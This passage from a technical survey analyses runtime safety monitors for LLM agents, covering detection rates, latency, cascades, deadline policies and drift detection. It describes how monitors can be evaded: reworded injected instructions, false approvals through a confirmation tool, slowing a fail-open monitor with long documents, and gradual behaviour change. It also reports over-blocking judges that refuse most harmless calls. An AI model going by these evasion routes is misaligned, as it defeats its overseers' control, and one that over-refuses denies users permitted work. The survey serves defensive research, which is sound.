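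The error rates apply to DonkeyRail's surface-overlap measures, not to neural embeddings. An encoder might recognise a reworded instruction that shares few words with the original. But the argument about authorisation applies to any detector that reads only the text. An exact quotation will be close to its source in embedding space whether or not the user asked for it. The swapped-payee invoices of Shahriyar and colleagues show a related weakness. A similarity score is therefore safer as one predicate in a rule that also checks the user's request and the policy.

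### Results on live agents

Replaying a recording can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. Several studies have tested monitors on running agents, mostly with predicates written as ordinary code. Their results show what explicit rules can achieve when the software can read the relevant facts directly.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules stopped 333 of them for inspection. In two categories, the rules never fired because the agent's programs didn't contain the requested fault. Excluding those categories, the rules stopped 91 percent of programs, consistent with the reported "over 90%". When the researchers inspected the stopped programs, they judged 17 percent harmless and let them run. Among the other categories, the rules did worst on side-channel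 vulnerabilities, where they stopped only 3 of 25 programs.

Another test of AgentSpec used an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, the agent carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79 percent of the time, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

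Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that AgentSpec can express and enforce suitable rules, but not that the rules would catch new hazards. In a better test of that, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios. On the rest, its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code. For the robot arm, they had 96 percent precision but only 71 percent recall.

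Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy. The tests used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with another language model playing the customer. The table gives results for agents based on the open model Qwen3-32B. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

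| Guard | Shop: policy followed | Shop: task completed | Airline: policy followed | Airline: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C's perfect compliance is expected, because it rejects any call that would break its encoded rules. Task completion is more informative, because a guard could also comply perfectly by blocking everything. Agent-C more than doubled completion in the shop tasks, partly because an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking the policy. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C. AgentSpec's results also depend on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language.

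DynaGuard is the only learned judge in the comparison. It doubled compliance in the shop tasks but cut completion from 25.5 to 9.6 percent, which suggests it also rejected many proper calls.

Agent-C improved stronger agents less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised compliance in the shop from 93.0 to 100 percent and completion from 76.5 to 80.5 percent. The difference was larger when customers tried to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment account. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the policy in 4 of 17 such shop scenarios and completed the harmful task in 5. With Agent-C, it complied in all 17 and therefore completed no harmful tasks, since a run counts as harmful only if it also breaks the policy.

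Some of the rules require the customer's confirmation. The trace had no event for this, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that records an approval. An agent that calls this tool without asking the customer would satisfy the rule with a false record.

*Reason Less, Verify More* concerns tools that carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, 78 percent of gpt-4o-mini's failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. Adding four gates that check the database before the agent changes a booking raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, with 250 runs in each condition. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave nearly the same result, a rise from 30.8 to 43.1 percent.

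Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. This pattern suggests that the blocks themselves helped, though the agent may also have learned from the reasons given for each block.

The gates differed greatly in quality. The study counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the blocked change:

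| Gate | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gain in task success. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, which shows that deterministic code applies a badly written rule as reliably as a good one. An operator who looked only at overall task success would have missed these errors because the gains from the cancellation gate outweighed them.

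In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The gate used the database and ignored the customer's account, so the lie affected the model but not the monitor's history.

The benefit depends on how the tools behave. Gates had no clear effect in a shop where the tools themselves refuse forbidden changes. Success there was 62.5 percent without gates and 57.8 percent with them. On another benchmark, the gate never fired in 200 tasks. With the stronger model gpt-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but nobody has repeated the test and the confidence interval for the increase nearly includes zero. The gates were also written and tested on the same tasks, so they may work less well on new ones.

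A correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish its task. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also gives advice. In its example, a company manual requires a travel agent to check a trip's distance before booking it. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the call and tells it to check the distance. It also blocks the agent from ending the session before it has made the requested booking.

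MENTOR is a hybrid monitor. A language model turns the task description and the tools' text outputs into symbols, and an automaton-like graph and a solver then determine which tool calls comply. Anand and colleagues report that in tests on three benchmarks covering eight domains, small open models with this monitor followed the manuals more often than proprietary models without it. A wrong symbol could lead MENTOR to give bad advice as well as a bad verdict.

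In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models left out a required tool call in 52 to 57 percent of their failures. They added rule-based checks for invalid arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls. The checks recovered only 19.9 percent of failures, but their false positive rate was 0.5 percent. The benchmark measures general reliability as well as safety, so these rates aren't comparable with those for attacks. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose platform is one of the three in the benchmark, but they tested the checks on a different one.

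### Coverage by type of violation

A monitor's coverage depends on the kind of violation, since each kind requires different information:

| Type of violation | What detection requires | Evidence | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | A rule for the action and the correct current state | The cancellation gate was right in all 161 blocks, the baggage gate in 2 of 42 | Actions that no rule names |
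| Sequence | A log of all relevant earlier steps, including approvals | Agent-C prevented every breach of its encoded rules | Violations hidden by a missing step or a false approval |
| Provenance | A link from each value to the lookup that returned it | The payee rule had 70.0% detection and 24.0% benign firing | Theft through a known payee or a compromised lookup tool |
| Timing | Reliable clock times | MonPoly was correct on artificial traces, but the recorded attacks have no clock times | Violations with missing or false times |
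| Content | A learned predicate and the policy that applies | General rules fired on 23.6% of unsafe and 16.3% of safe R-Judge records | Reworded instructions and harmful text in an ordinary call |
| Several runs | Runs that differ only in the secret data | A proof that one trace can't settle the question | Leaks that look like ordinary messages |
| Unforeseen behaviour | An anomaly score, or a default that blocks whatever no rule permits | All 136 missed STAC chains ended in an action outside the five classes | Harm that resembles normal work |

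## How detection latency trades against coverage

A monitor can detect a violation but report it too late to prevent the harm. The checks with the widest coverage, such as a language model that reads the whole context, tend to be the slowest, and some rules can't produce a verdict until more events arrive. An operator therefore has to decide how long each action may wait for a check, and which violations to leave uncaught because the checks that would catch them take too long.

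### The parts of latency

Detection latency has four parts, and the reaction comes after them:

$$T_{\text{detect}} = T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{transport}} + T_{\text{predicate}} + T_{\text{rule}}, \qquad T_{\text{stop}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{react}}$$

The *wait* is the time until the events the rule needs have arrived. A monitor can report a missing notification only after its deadline has passed, and a monitor that requires a second detection has to wait for another event. *Transport* moves the event from the system to the monitor and includes filtering and logging. *Predicate evaluation* assigns true or false to each condition, and *rule evaluation* updates the monitor's state and computes the verdict.

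The reaction can be almost immediate if the software only has to refuse a held call, but it takes much longer if a person has to act. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested a language-model agent that recommends responses to security alerts, such as blocking an address. The agent took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposed action, and a person then had to approve every proposal.

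The largest part of detection latency determines which component is worth speeding up. If a model takes a second to evaluate a predicate, a rule engine that runs ten times faster makes no noticeable difference.

### Lead before the harm

Whether a verdict can prevent harm depends on its *lead*, the margin between the verdict and the harm:

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{verdict}}$$

A monitor can prevent harm only if the time between its verdict and the harm is longer than the time needed to respond. A verdict that takes a minute is early enough if the agent needs another ten minutes to do damage, but even a millisecond is too long if a money transfer has already gone through.

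Kekatos and colleagues measured lead in their replay of recorded attacks by comparing the first alert with the final harmful call:

| First alert | AgentDojo (1,931 successful attacks) | STAC (483 chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

Early alerts on AgentDojo had a median lead of one tool call, a mean of 2.19 and a maximum of 13. STAC had few early alerts because its attacks consist of ordinary steps followed by one harmful step.

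These figures limit what each arrangement could prevent. If the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding any calls, it can prevent at most the 52.4 percent of AgentDojo attacks that had an early alert. If it holds calls, it can also stop those with an alert at the last moment, which raises the limit to 70.1 percent. On STAC, holding raises it from 11.8 to 73.3 percent. (This exceeds the STAC detection rate given earlier, which counts only alarms on the final step.)

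Some of the early alerts may be coincidences. The same rules fire on many harmless runs, so an alert in an attacked run may concern an action the user asked for. Blocking that action would not necessarily have stopped the attack. The recordings also lack clock times, so nobody can convert these lead times into seconds.

How early a monitor stops a run also depends on where the check happens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guards to the same simulated household robot and attacked it with malicious instructions. They compared how long each intercepted run lasted with how long the same task took without a guard. Llama Guard stopped runs after 2 to 6 percent of the unguarded time, depending on the attack, when it read only the user's instruction, and after 30 to 88 percent when it read the finished plan. AgentSpec took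 practically no time to evaluate its rules, but it checks each action just before execution, so it stopped runs after 51 to 115 percent of the unguarded time.

Llama Guard missed 40.0 percent of attacks when it read the instruction and 44.4 percent when it read the plan, so waiting for the plan didn't improve detection. But an early check can use only the information available at that point. The payee rule, for example, has nothing to check until the agent names a payee.

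### What different checks cost

Ferrando measured the time taken to pass events to monitors separately from the time any real check would take. The test monitors ran in the same process as the agent and returned a verdict immediately. Eight monitors added 869 microseconds to a tool call, only about three times as much as one, because the first monitor adds the largest fixed delay. The test did not cover simultaneous requests or remote monitors, which would add network delay.

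When an operator needs a reliable record of approvals, logging an event may take longer than checking it. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), writing a log entry to disk before continuing took a median of 4.1 milliseconds, and 1 percent of writes took more than 11.6 milliseconds. Leaving the entry in a memory buffer took less than 0.01 milliseconds, but a crash could erase it.

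Several teams have measured real checks. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, compared explicit rules for coding agents with a local language model that judged the same calls. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, trained a small classifier to find planted instructions in the text that tools return. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether the agent should carry out an action, ask the user or refuse. Koutidis and colleagues placed a proxy around their security agent, in which one model call screens the input, a second produces the answer and a third screens the output.

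| Check | Set-up | Median or mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules, Hegelich and colleagues | Per decision | 0.03 ms |
| First monitor, Ferrando | Passing the event only, no real check | 0.28 ms |
| Small classifier, Dingeto and Leeney | Per tool response, one processor core | 39 ms |
| Local model as judge, Hegelich and colleagues | Per decision | 142 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, Chen and colleagues | Per step, one A40 graphics processor | 150 ms |
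| Safety Sentry, Chen and colleagues | Per step, same processor | 1,570 ms |
| Guardrail proxy, Koutidis and colleagues | Per request, three model calls on one desktop-class chip | 14,140 ms |

The rows come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Exact rules take microseconds, a small classifier takes tens of milliseconds, and language models take from about a tenth of a second to many seconds.

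In the last row, the extra time improved detection. The security agent's model alone took a median of 0.31 seconds and recognised 25.0 percent of 200 attacks. The proxy recognised 94.5 percent and wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines. Harmless requests took longest, about 10 to 15 seconds, because they went through all three calls. The proxy rejected most attacks after one call of about half a second. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person reviews the response anyway, but not for an immediate decision such as a login.

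Slower checks don't always detect more. In the tests of Hegelich and colleagues, the local model blocked every attack but also refused 98.3 percent of harmless calls, so its perfect detection rate has little value. The rules blocked 93.9 percent of attacks they hadn't been fitted to and no harmless calls. After an audit, the rules blocked all the test attacks, as did a combination that used the model's output as advice but left the decision to the rules. Consulting the model therefore added 142 milliseconds per call without improving on the audited rules' detection rate. However, that rate shows only that the rules now cover the known cases. The comparison can't measure how much a model would help against attacks the audit didn't anticipate, where it would be most useful.

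Rules can also use history without adding much latency. Hegelich and colleagues' system keeps a ledger of which data has passed through shared files, and updating it took about 24 microseconds per step whether a run had 1 step or 50. A policy without history missed 4 of 12 multi-step attacks, even with an ideal description of each task. The full system caught all 12 and took 267 microseconds per step. The researchers designed both the system and the attacks, so the result doesn't establish how many attacks a ledger would catch elsewhere.

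The length of a model's output also affects its speed. Llama Guard 3 produced an average of 3 tokens (words or parts of words), while Safety Sentry produced 78, including a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. Safety Sentry gives its decision first, so the software could act on it without waiting for the rest. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, capping the output reduced the latency of a model with 9 billion parameters to about 303 milliseconds. The same study shows that a poor choice of model can waste time. A classifier built for textual inference took about 200 to 260 milliseconds and intercepted only 8 to 10 percent of malicious requests, whereas a small language model took about 490 milliseconds and intercepted 94 to 96 percent.

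How often a monitor consults a language model affects run time as much as how long each consultation takes. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that asks a language model about critical system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system). On harmless tasks, the monitor made an average of 7.8 of these model-based decisions per run, and the average run time rose from 60 to 108 seconds. If the decisions account for all the added time, each took about 6 seconds. Listing more resources as always allowed or always forbidden would reduce the number of decisions, but the paper warns that such lists could fit the known attacks too closely.

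On the household robot, guards that made several model calls took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds per task, while single classifiers took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. The slowest guard, RoboSafe, missed 7 percent of attacks but also intercepted 91 percent of safe instructions. The next slowest took 9.7 seconds and missed 22 percent of attacks. Time alone therefore explains little of the difference in detection.

### Cascades

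In a *cascade*, cheap checks settle most calls and pass on the rest. Suppose exact rules take 0.5 milliseconds on every call, a classifier takes 40 milliseconds on 10 percent of calls, and a language model takes 1.5 seconds on 2 percent. The average wait is

$$0.5 + 0.10 \times 40 + 0.02 \times 1500 = 34.5\ \text{ms}$$

This is far less than the 1.5 seconds per call that the language model would need if it checked everything. But hardly any call waits for the average time:

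| Share of calls | Checks | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rules | 0.5 ms |
| 8% | Rules and classifier | 40.5 ms |
| 2% | All three | 1,540.5 ms |

If the slowest 2 percent of calls are spread at random, a run of 50 calls has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. An operator who promises users a maximum delay has to plan for these slow calls.

A cascade also loses violations at each tier. Suppose only the last tier may block, and the three tiers wrongly clear 5, 10 and 5 percent of the violations that reach them. The share caught is

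$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$$

The cascade misses 19 percent of violations, although no single tier misses more than 10 percent. The operator has to measure each tier's miss rate on the violations that reach that tier, because the obvious ones may not reach it.

The same filtering also reduces unnecessary blocks. The language model checks only 2 percent of harmless calls, so if it wrongly blocks 5 percent of those, it blocks about 0.1 percent of all harmless calls. If errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 calls then has a 5 percent chance of an unnecessary block, compared with 92 percent if the model checked every call.

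The cascade detects more violations if an exact rule can block calls on its own. Suppose the first tier blocks half of all violations, clears 5 percent and passes the remaining 45 percent to the later tiers. If those tiers keep their error rates, the cascade catches $0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.90 \times 0.95$, or 88 percent. Blocking is sensible for an exact rule such as the payee rule, but a broad rule with many false alarms should only pass calls to the later tiers.

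*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports timings for a real cascade. Two fast layers check where the data in an action came from, and a language model judges only the 3.1 percent of action decisions they leave unresolved. Each judgement takes 1.2 seconds, and a typical run contains two action decisions. The cascade therefore adds an average of 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.40 seconds if the model judged every action.

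Koutidis and colleagues found that a cascade can miss many attacks when its first model is weak. They put a model with 3 billion parameters in front of their proxy and sent on only the requests it classified as hostile. Median latency fell from 14.14 to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell from 94.5 to 58.0 percent because the small model cleared many attacks that the proxy would have caught. When the proxy also checked the cleared requests, recall rose to 95.0 percent. The speed advantage disappeared, however, because the system then averaged 3.64 model calls per request, more than the 3 calls that the proxy alone makes for a harmless request.

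A simpler first tier avoided this loss. It used text patterns to find disguised instructions, such as encoded text or look-alike letters, and could block a request but never clear one. It raised recall from 94.5 to 95.0 percent without adding false alarms. Median latency barely fell, from 14.14 to 14.11 seconds, because most requests are harmless and still went through the proxy. A first tier saves time on ordinary traffic only if it is allowed to clear requests, but then it can also clear attacks by mistake.

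### Held calls, parallel checks and deadlines

Holding every call adds the full checking time to the agent's work. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step, so a check of 1.57 seconds lengthens each step by 42 percent. Parallel checking avoids this delay, but it can prevent harm only if it finishes within the lead. At the pace of these tests, a lead of one call would be just under four seconds. Safety Sentry could finish a check in that time, but the guardrail proxy could not.

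The two methods work well together if the monitor starts each check as early as possible. For example, a rule might require confirmation of a payment after an email announces new bank details. The monitor can classify the email when it arrives, while the agent is still working on its next step. When the agent requests the payment, the monitor only has to look up the stored label, the payee and any confirmation, which takes microseconds. Only predicates about the payment request itself have to wait for it.

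This method requires the classification to finish before the payment request. Otherwise, the software has to hold the payment until the label arrives. The monitor also has to process events at least as fast as the agent produces them, or it falls further behind with every event.

A sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) can make it safer to delay a decision on commands that change files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) measures an overhead for coding agents of about 0.5 seconds when a command is allowed and about 1.5 seconds when it is blocked. The software takes a snapshot, scans the system twice, traces the command and removes the snapshot after the decision. Without a sandbox, blocking can be faster than allowing. In Ferrando's test, blocking took 144 microseconds less because the software skipped the tool call.

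A held call needs a deadline, or a stalled monitor can stop the agent indefinitely. The operator also has to choose what happens when the deadline passes. Suppose the three-tier cascade has a deadline of one second, so that the language model never answers in time:

| Deadline policy | Violations blocked | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the model | 81% | About 0.1% |
| Fail-open after one second | 0% | 0% |
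| Fail-closed after one second | 86% | About 2% |

The fail-open cascade blocks nothing because only the last tier may block. The fail-closed cascade blocks every call that reaches the last tier, including about 86 percent of violations (0.95 × 0.90). It blocks slightly more violations than the complete cascade, but about 20 times as many harmless calls.

Checking times also vary, so an operator should set the deadline by the slowest checks rather than the median. The guardrail proxy answered half of its requests within 14.14 seconds, 95 percent within 27.41 seconds and 99 percent within 32.90 seconds. Dingeto and Leeney's classifier had a median of 39 milliseconds and answered 95 percent of requests within 72 milliseconds. Under a fail-open policy, which lets a request through when its check misses the deadline, an attacker can bypass the monitor by slowing it down, for example with long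 documents that take a model longer to read.

The policy can differ by action. Failing closed suits a payment, which may be impossible to reverse, and failing open suits reading the transaction history, if that can't cause harm. When time runs out, the software can also ask the user whether to proceed. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent interruptions train users to approve serious requests without thinking, so this option works only if checks rarely miss the deadline.

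In Ferrando's system, a late verdict can't change a decision the software has already made, but it can lead to a later escalation or corrective step. If an event fails to reach a monitor, the system marks that monitor as out of sync so that its outdated state doesn't silently affect later decisions.

### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can improve uncertain detections by looking at several events together. Suppose a judge's score is one standard deviation higher on average when an attacker controls the agent, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The monitor averages the last $n$ scores and uses a threshold that 1 percent of ordinary windows exceed. Its detection rate for a window that lies wholly within the attack is

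$$\Phi(\sqrt{n} - 2.33)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$:

| Events in the window | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 16 | 95% |

With 16 events, the monitor detects most attacks, but it may not do so until 16 events after the attack begins. The longest lead in the AgentDojo replay was 13 calls. If the monitor needed 16 more calls after the first warning sign, it would have reported all of those attacks too late. Correlated errors would also make the improvement smaller. Requiring detections in at least $k$ of the last $m$ events involves the same tradeoff between latency and coverage.

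A longer window delays the verdict only if the monitor has to wait for the window to fill or close. A rule that fires on the third device operation within 24 hours can fire as soon as the third operation occurs, just like a rule with a six-hour limit. The 24-hour rule also detects slower series of operations, but it uses more memory and raises more alarms about ordinary use.

### Detecting gradual change

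A fixed window suits one size of change. If an attacker makes an agent send slightly more external email than usual, a short window may not contain enough evidence, while a long one reacts slowly to a sudden burst. The *CUSUM* statistic, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence without fixing the number of events in advance. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of event $x$ in normal operation and $f_1(x)$ its probability after the change. The monitor starts with $S_0 = 0$ and updates

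$$S_k = \max\left(0,\; S_{k-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_k)}{f_0(x_k)}\right)$$

The detector fires when the sum $S_k$ reaches a threshold $h$. An event raises the sum if it is more likely after the change than during normal operation, and lowers it if it is less likely. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't lower it enough to hide a later attack.

The threshold limits false alarms. Starting from any given event in normal operation, the probability that the accumulated evidence ever reaches $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. It follows that the average interval between false alarms is at least $e^h$ events. For an interval of 10,000 events, the operator sets

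$$h = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$$

After the change, the sum grows on average by the *divergence* $D$ between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence each event provides:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h}{D}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of $D$ is the nat. The delay is about 9 events if $D$ is 1 nat per event and about 92 events if it is 0.1. For an agent that normally sends external email in 5 percent of its events, the two cases look roughly like this:

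| Share of external emails after the change | Divergence per event | Delay | Emails sent before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 nat | 9 events | 5 |
| 17% | 0.1 nat | 92 events | 16 |

The smaller change lets more emails through before the alarm, although the agent sends them at a lower rate. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises $h$ by 2.3, which adds about 2 events of delay for the larger change and 23 for the smaller one. The bound overestimates the false alarm rate, particularly for small changes. An operator who sets the threshold from recorded normal runs may therefore be able to lower it and detect the change sooner.

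The calculation assumes independent events and known distributions. An attacker who keeps the agent's behaviour close to normal reduces $D$ and lengthens the delay. Like other anomaly scores, CUSUM can raise an alarm without any violation, for instance when a new project requires more email.

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss gradual change. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes this problem in a system that detects overloaded agents. The system combines six signals, such as queue length and tool errors, into one index and fires when the index exceeds a threshold three times in a row. An early version recalculated the threshold as the 95th percentile of all values so far. Under sustained overload, the threshold rose with the index and the alarm never fired. The team fixed this by calculating the threshold from the first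 20 measurements and then freezing it.

Their system monitors workload rather than safety, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by changing an agent's behaviour slowly. Freezing the threshold would prevent this, but the monitor would then keep firing if the agent's legitimate work changed. A person can review such a change and approve a new baseline, so that an attacker can't move the threshold through slow changes alone.

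### Earlier alerts by prediction

Systems that forecast, such as ProbGuard, can warn earlier than any check of the current event, but most of their warnings may be false, as in the payment agent example above.

An operator can use such a forecast to choose which calls get slower checks. Suppose it marks 5 percent of all calls as risky, and the software sends those directly from the rules to the language model, whatever the rules find. With the cascade's timings, the average wait rises from 34.5 to about 108 milliseconds. If half of all violations occur among the marked calls, the monitor catches 95 percent of those and 81 percent of the rest, or 88 percent overall. The forecast improves detection here without blocking any calls itself. If it marks the wrong calls, the average wait still rises, but the monitor detects hardly more violations than before.

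### Violations that the monitor never reports

These latencies apply only to violations that the monitor detects. The rest continue until someone discovers them another way. Hegelich and colleagues describe an incident from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent to the Pentagon's unclassified network and gave it administrator credentials. The agent ran there for two months without any control over its actions, and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. A faster rule engine would not have helped, because no monitor was checking the agent's actions.

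If a monitor has coverage $c$ and latency $d$, and violations outside its coverage take time $D_0$ to discover, the average time to discovery is

$$c\,d + (1-c)\,D_0$$

If a monitor detects 95 percent of violations after one second and the rest take 60 days to discover, the average time to discovery is three days. Cutting the latency to a millisecond shortens this average by less than a second, while raising coverage to 97.5 percent shortens it by a day and a half. Low latency still matters for preventing the violations that the monitor covers.

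Slow checks can shorten the time it takes to discover violations that the live monitor missed, without holding up the agent. For example, the 14-second proxy can read the day's log overnight. If it finds half of the missed violations, the average time to discovery falls from three days to about a day and a half. This doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, but the operator can revoke its access the next morning instead of two months later.
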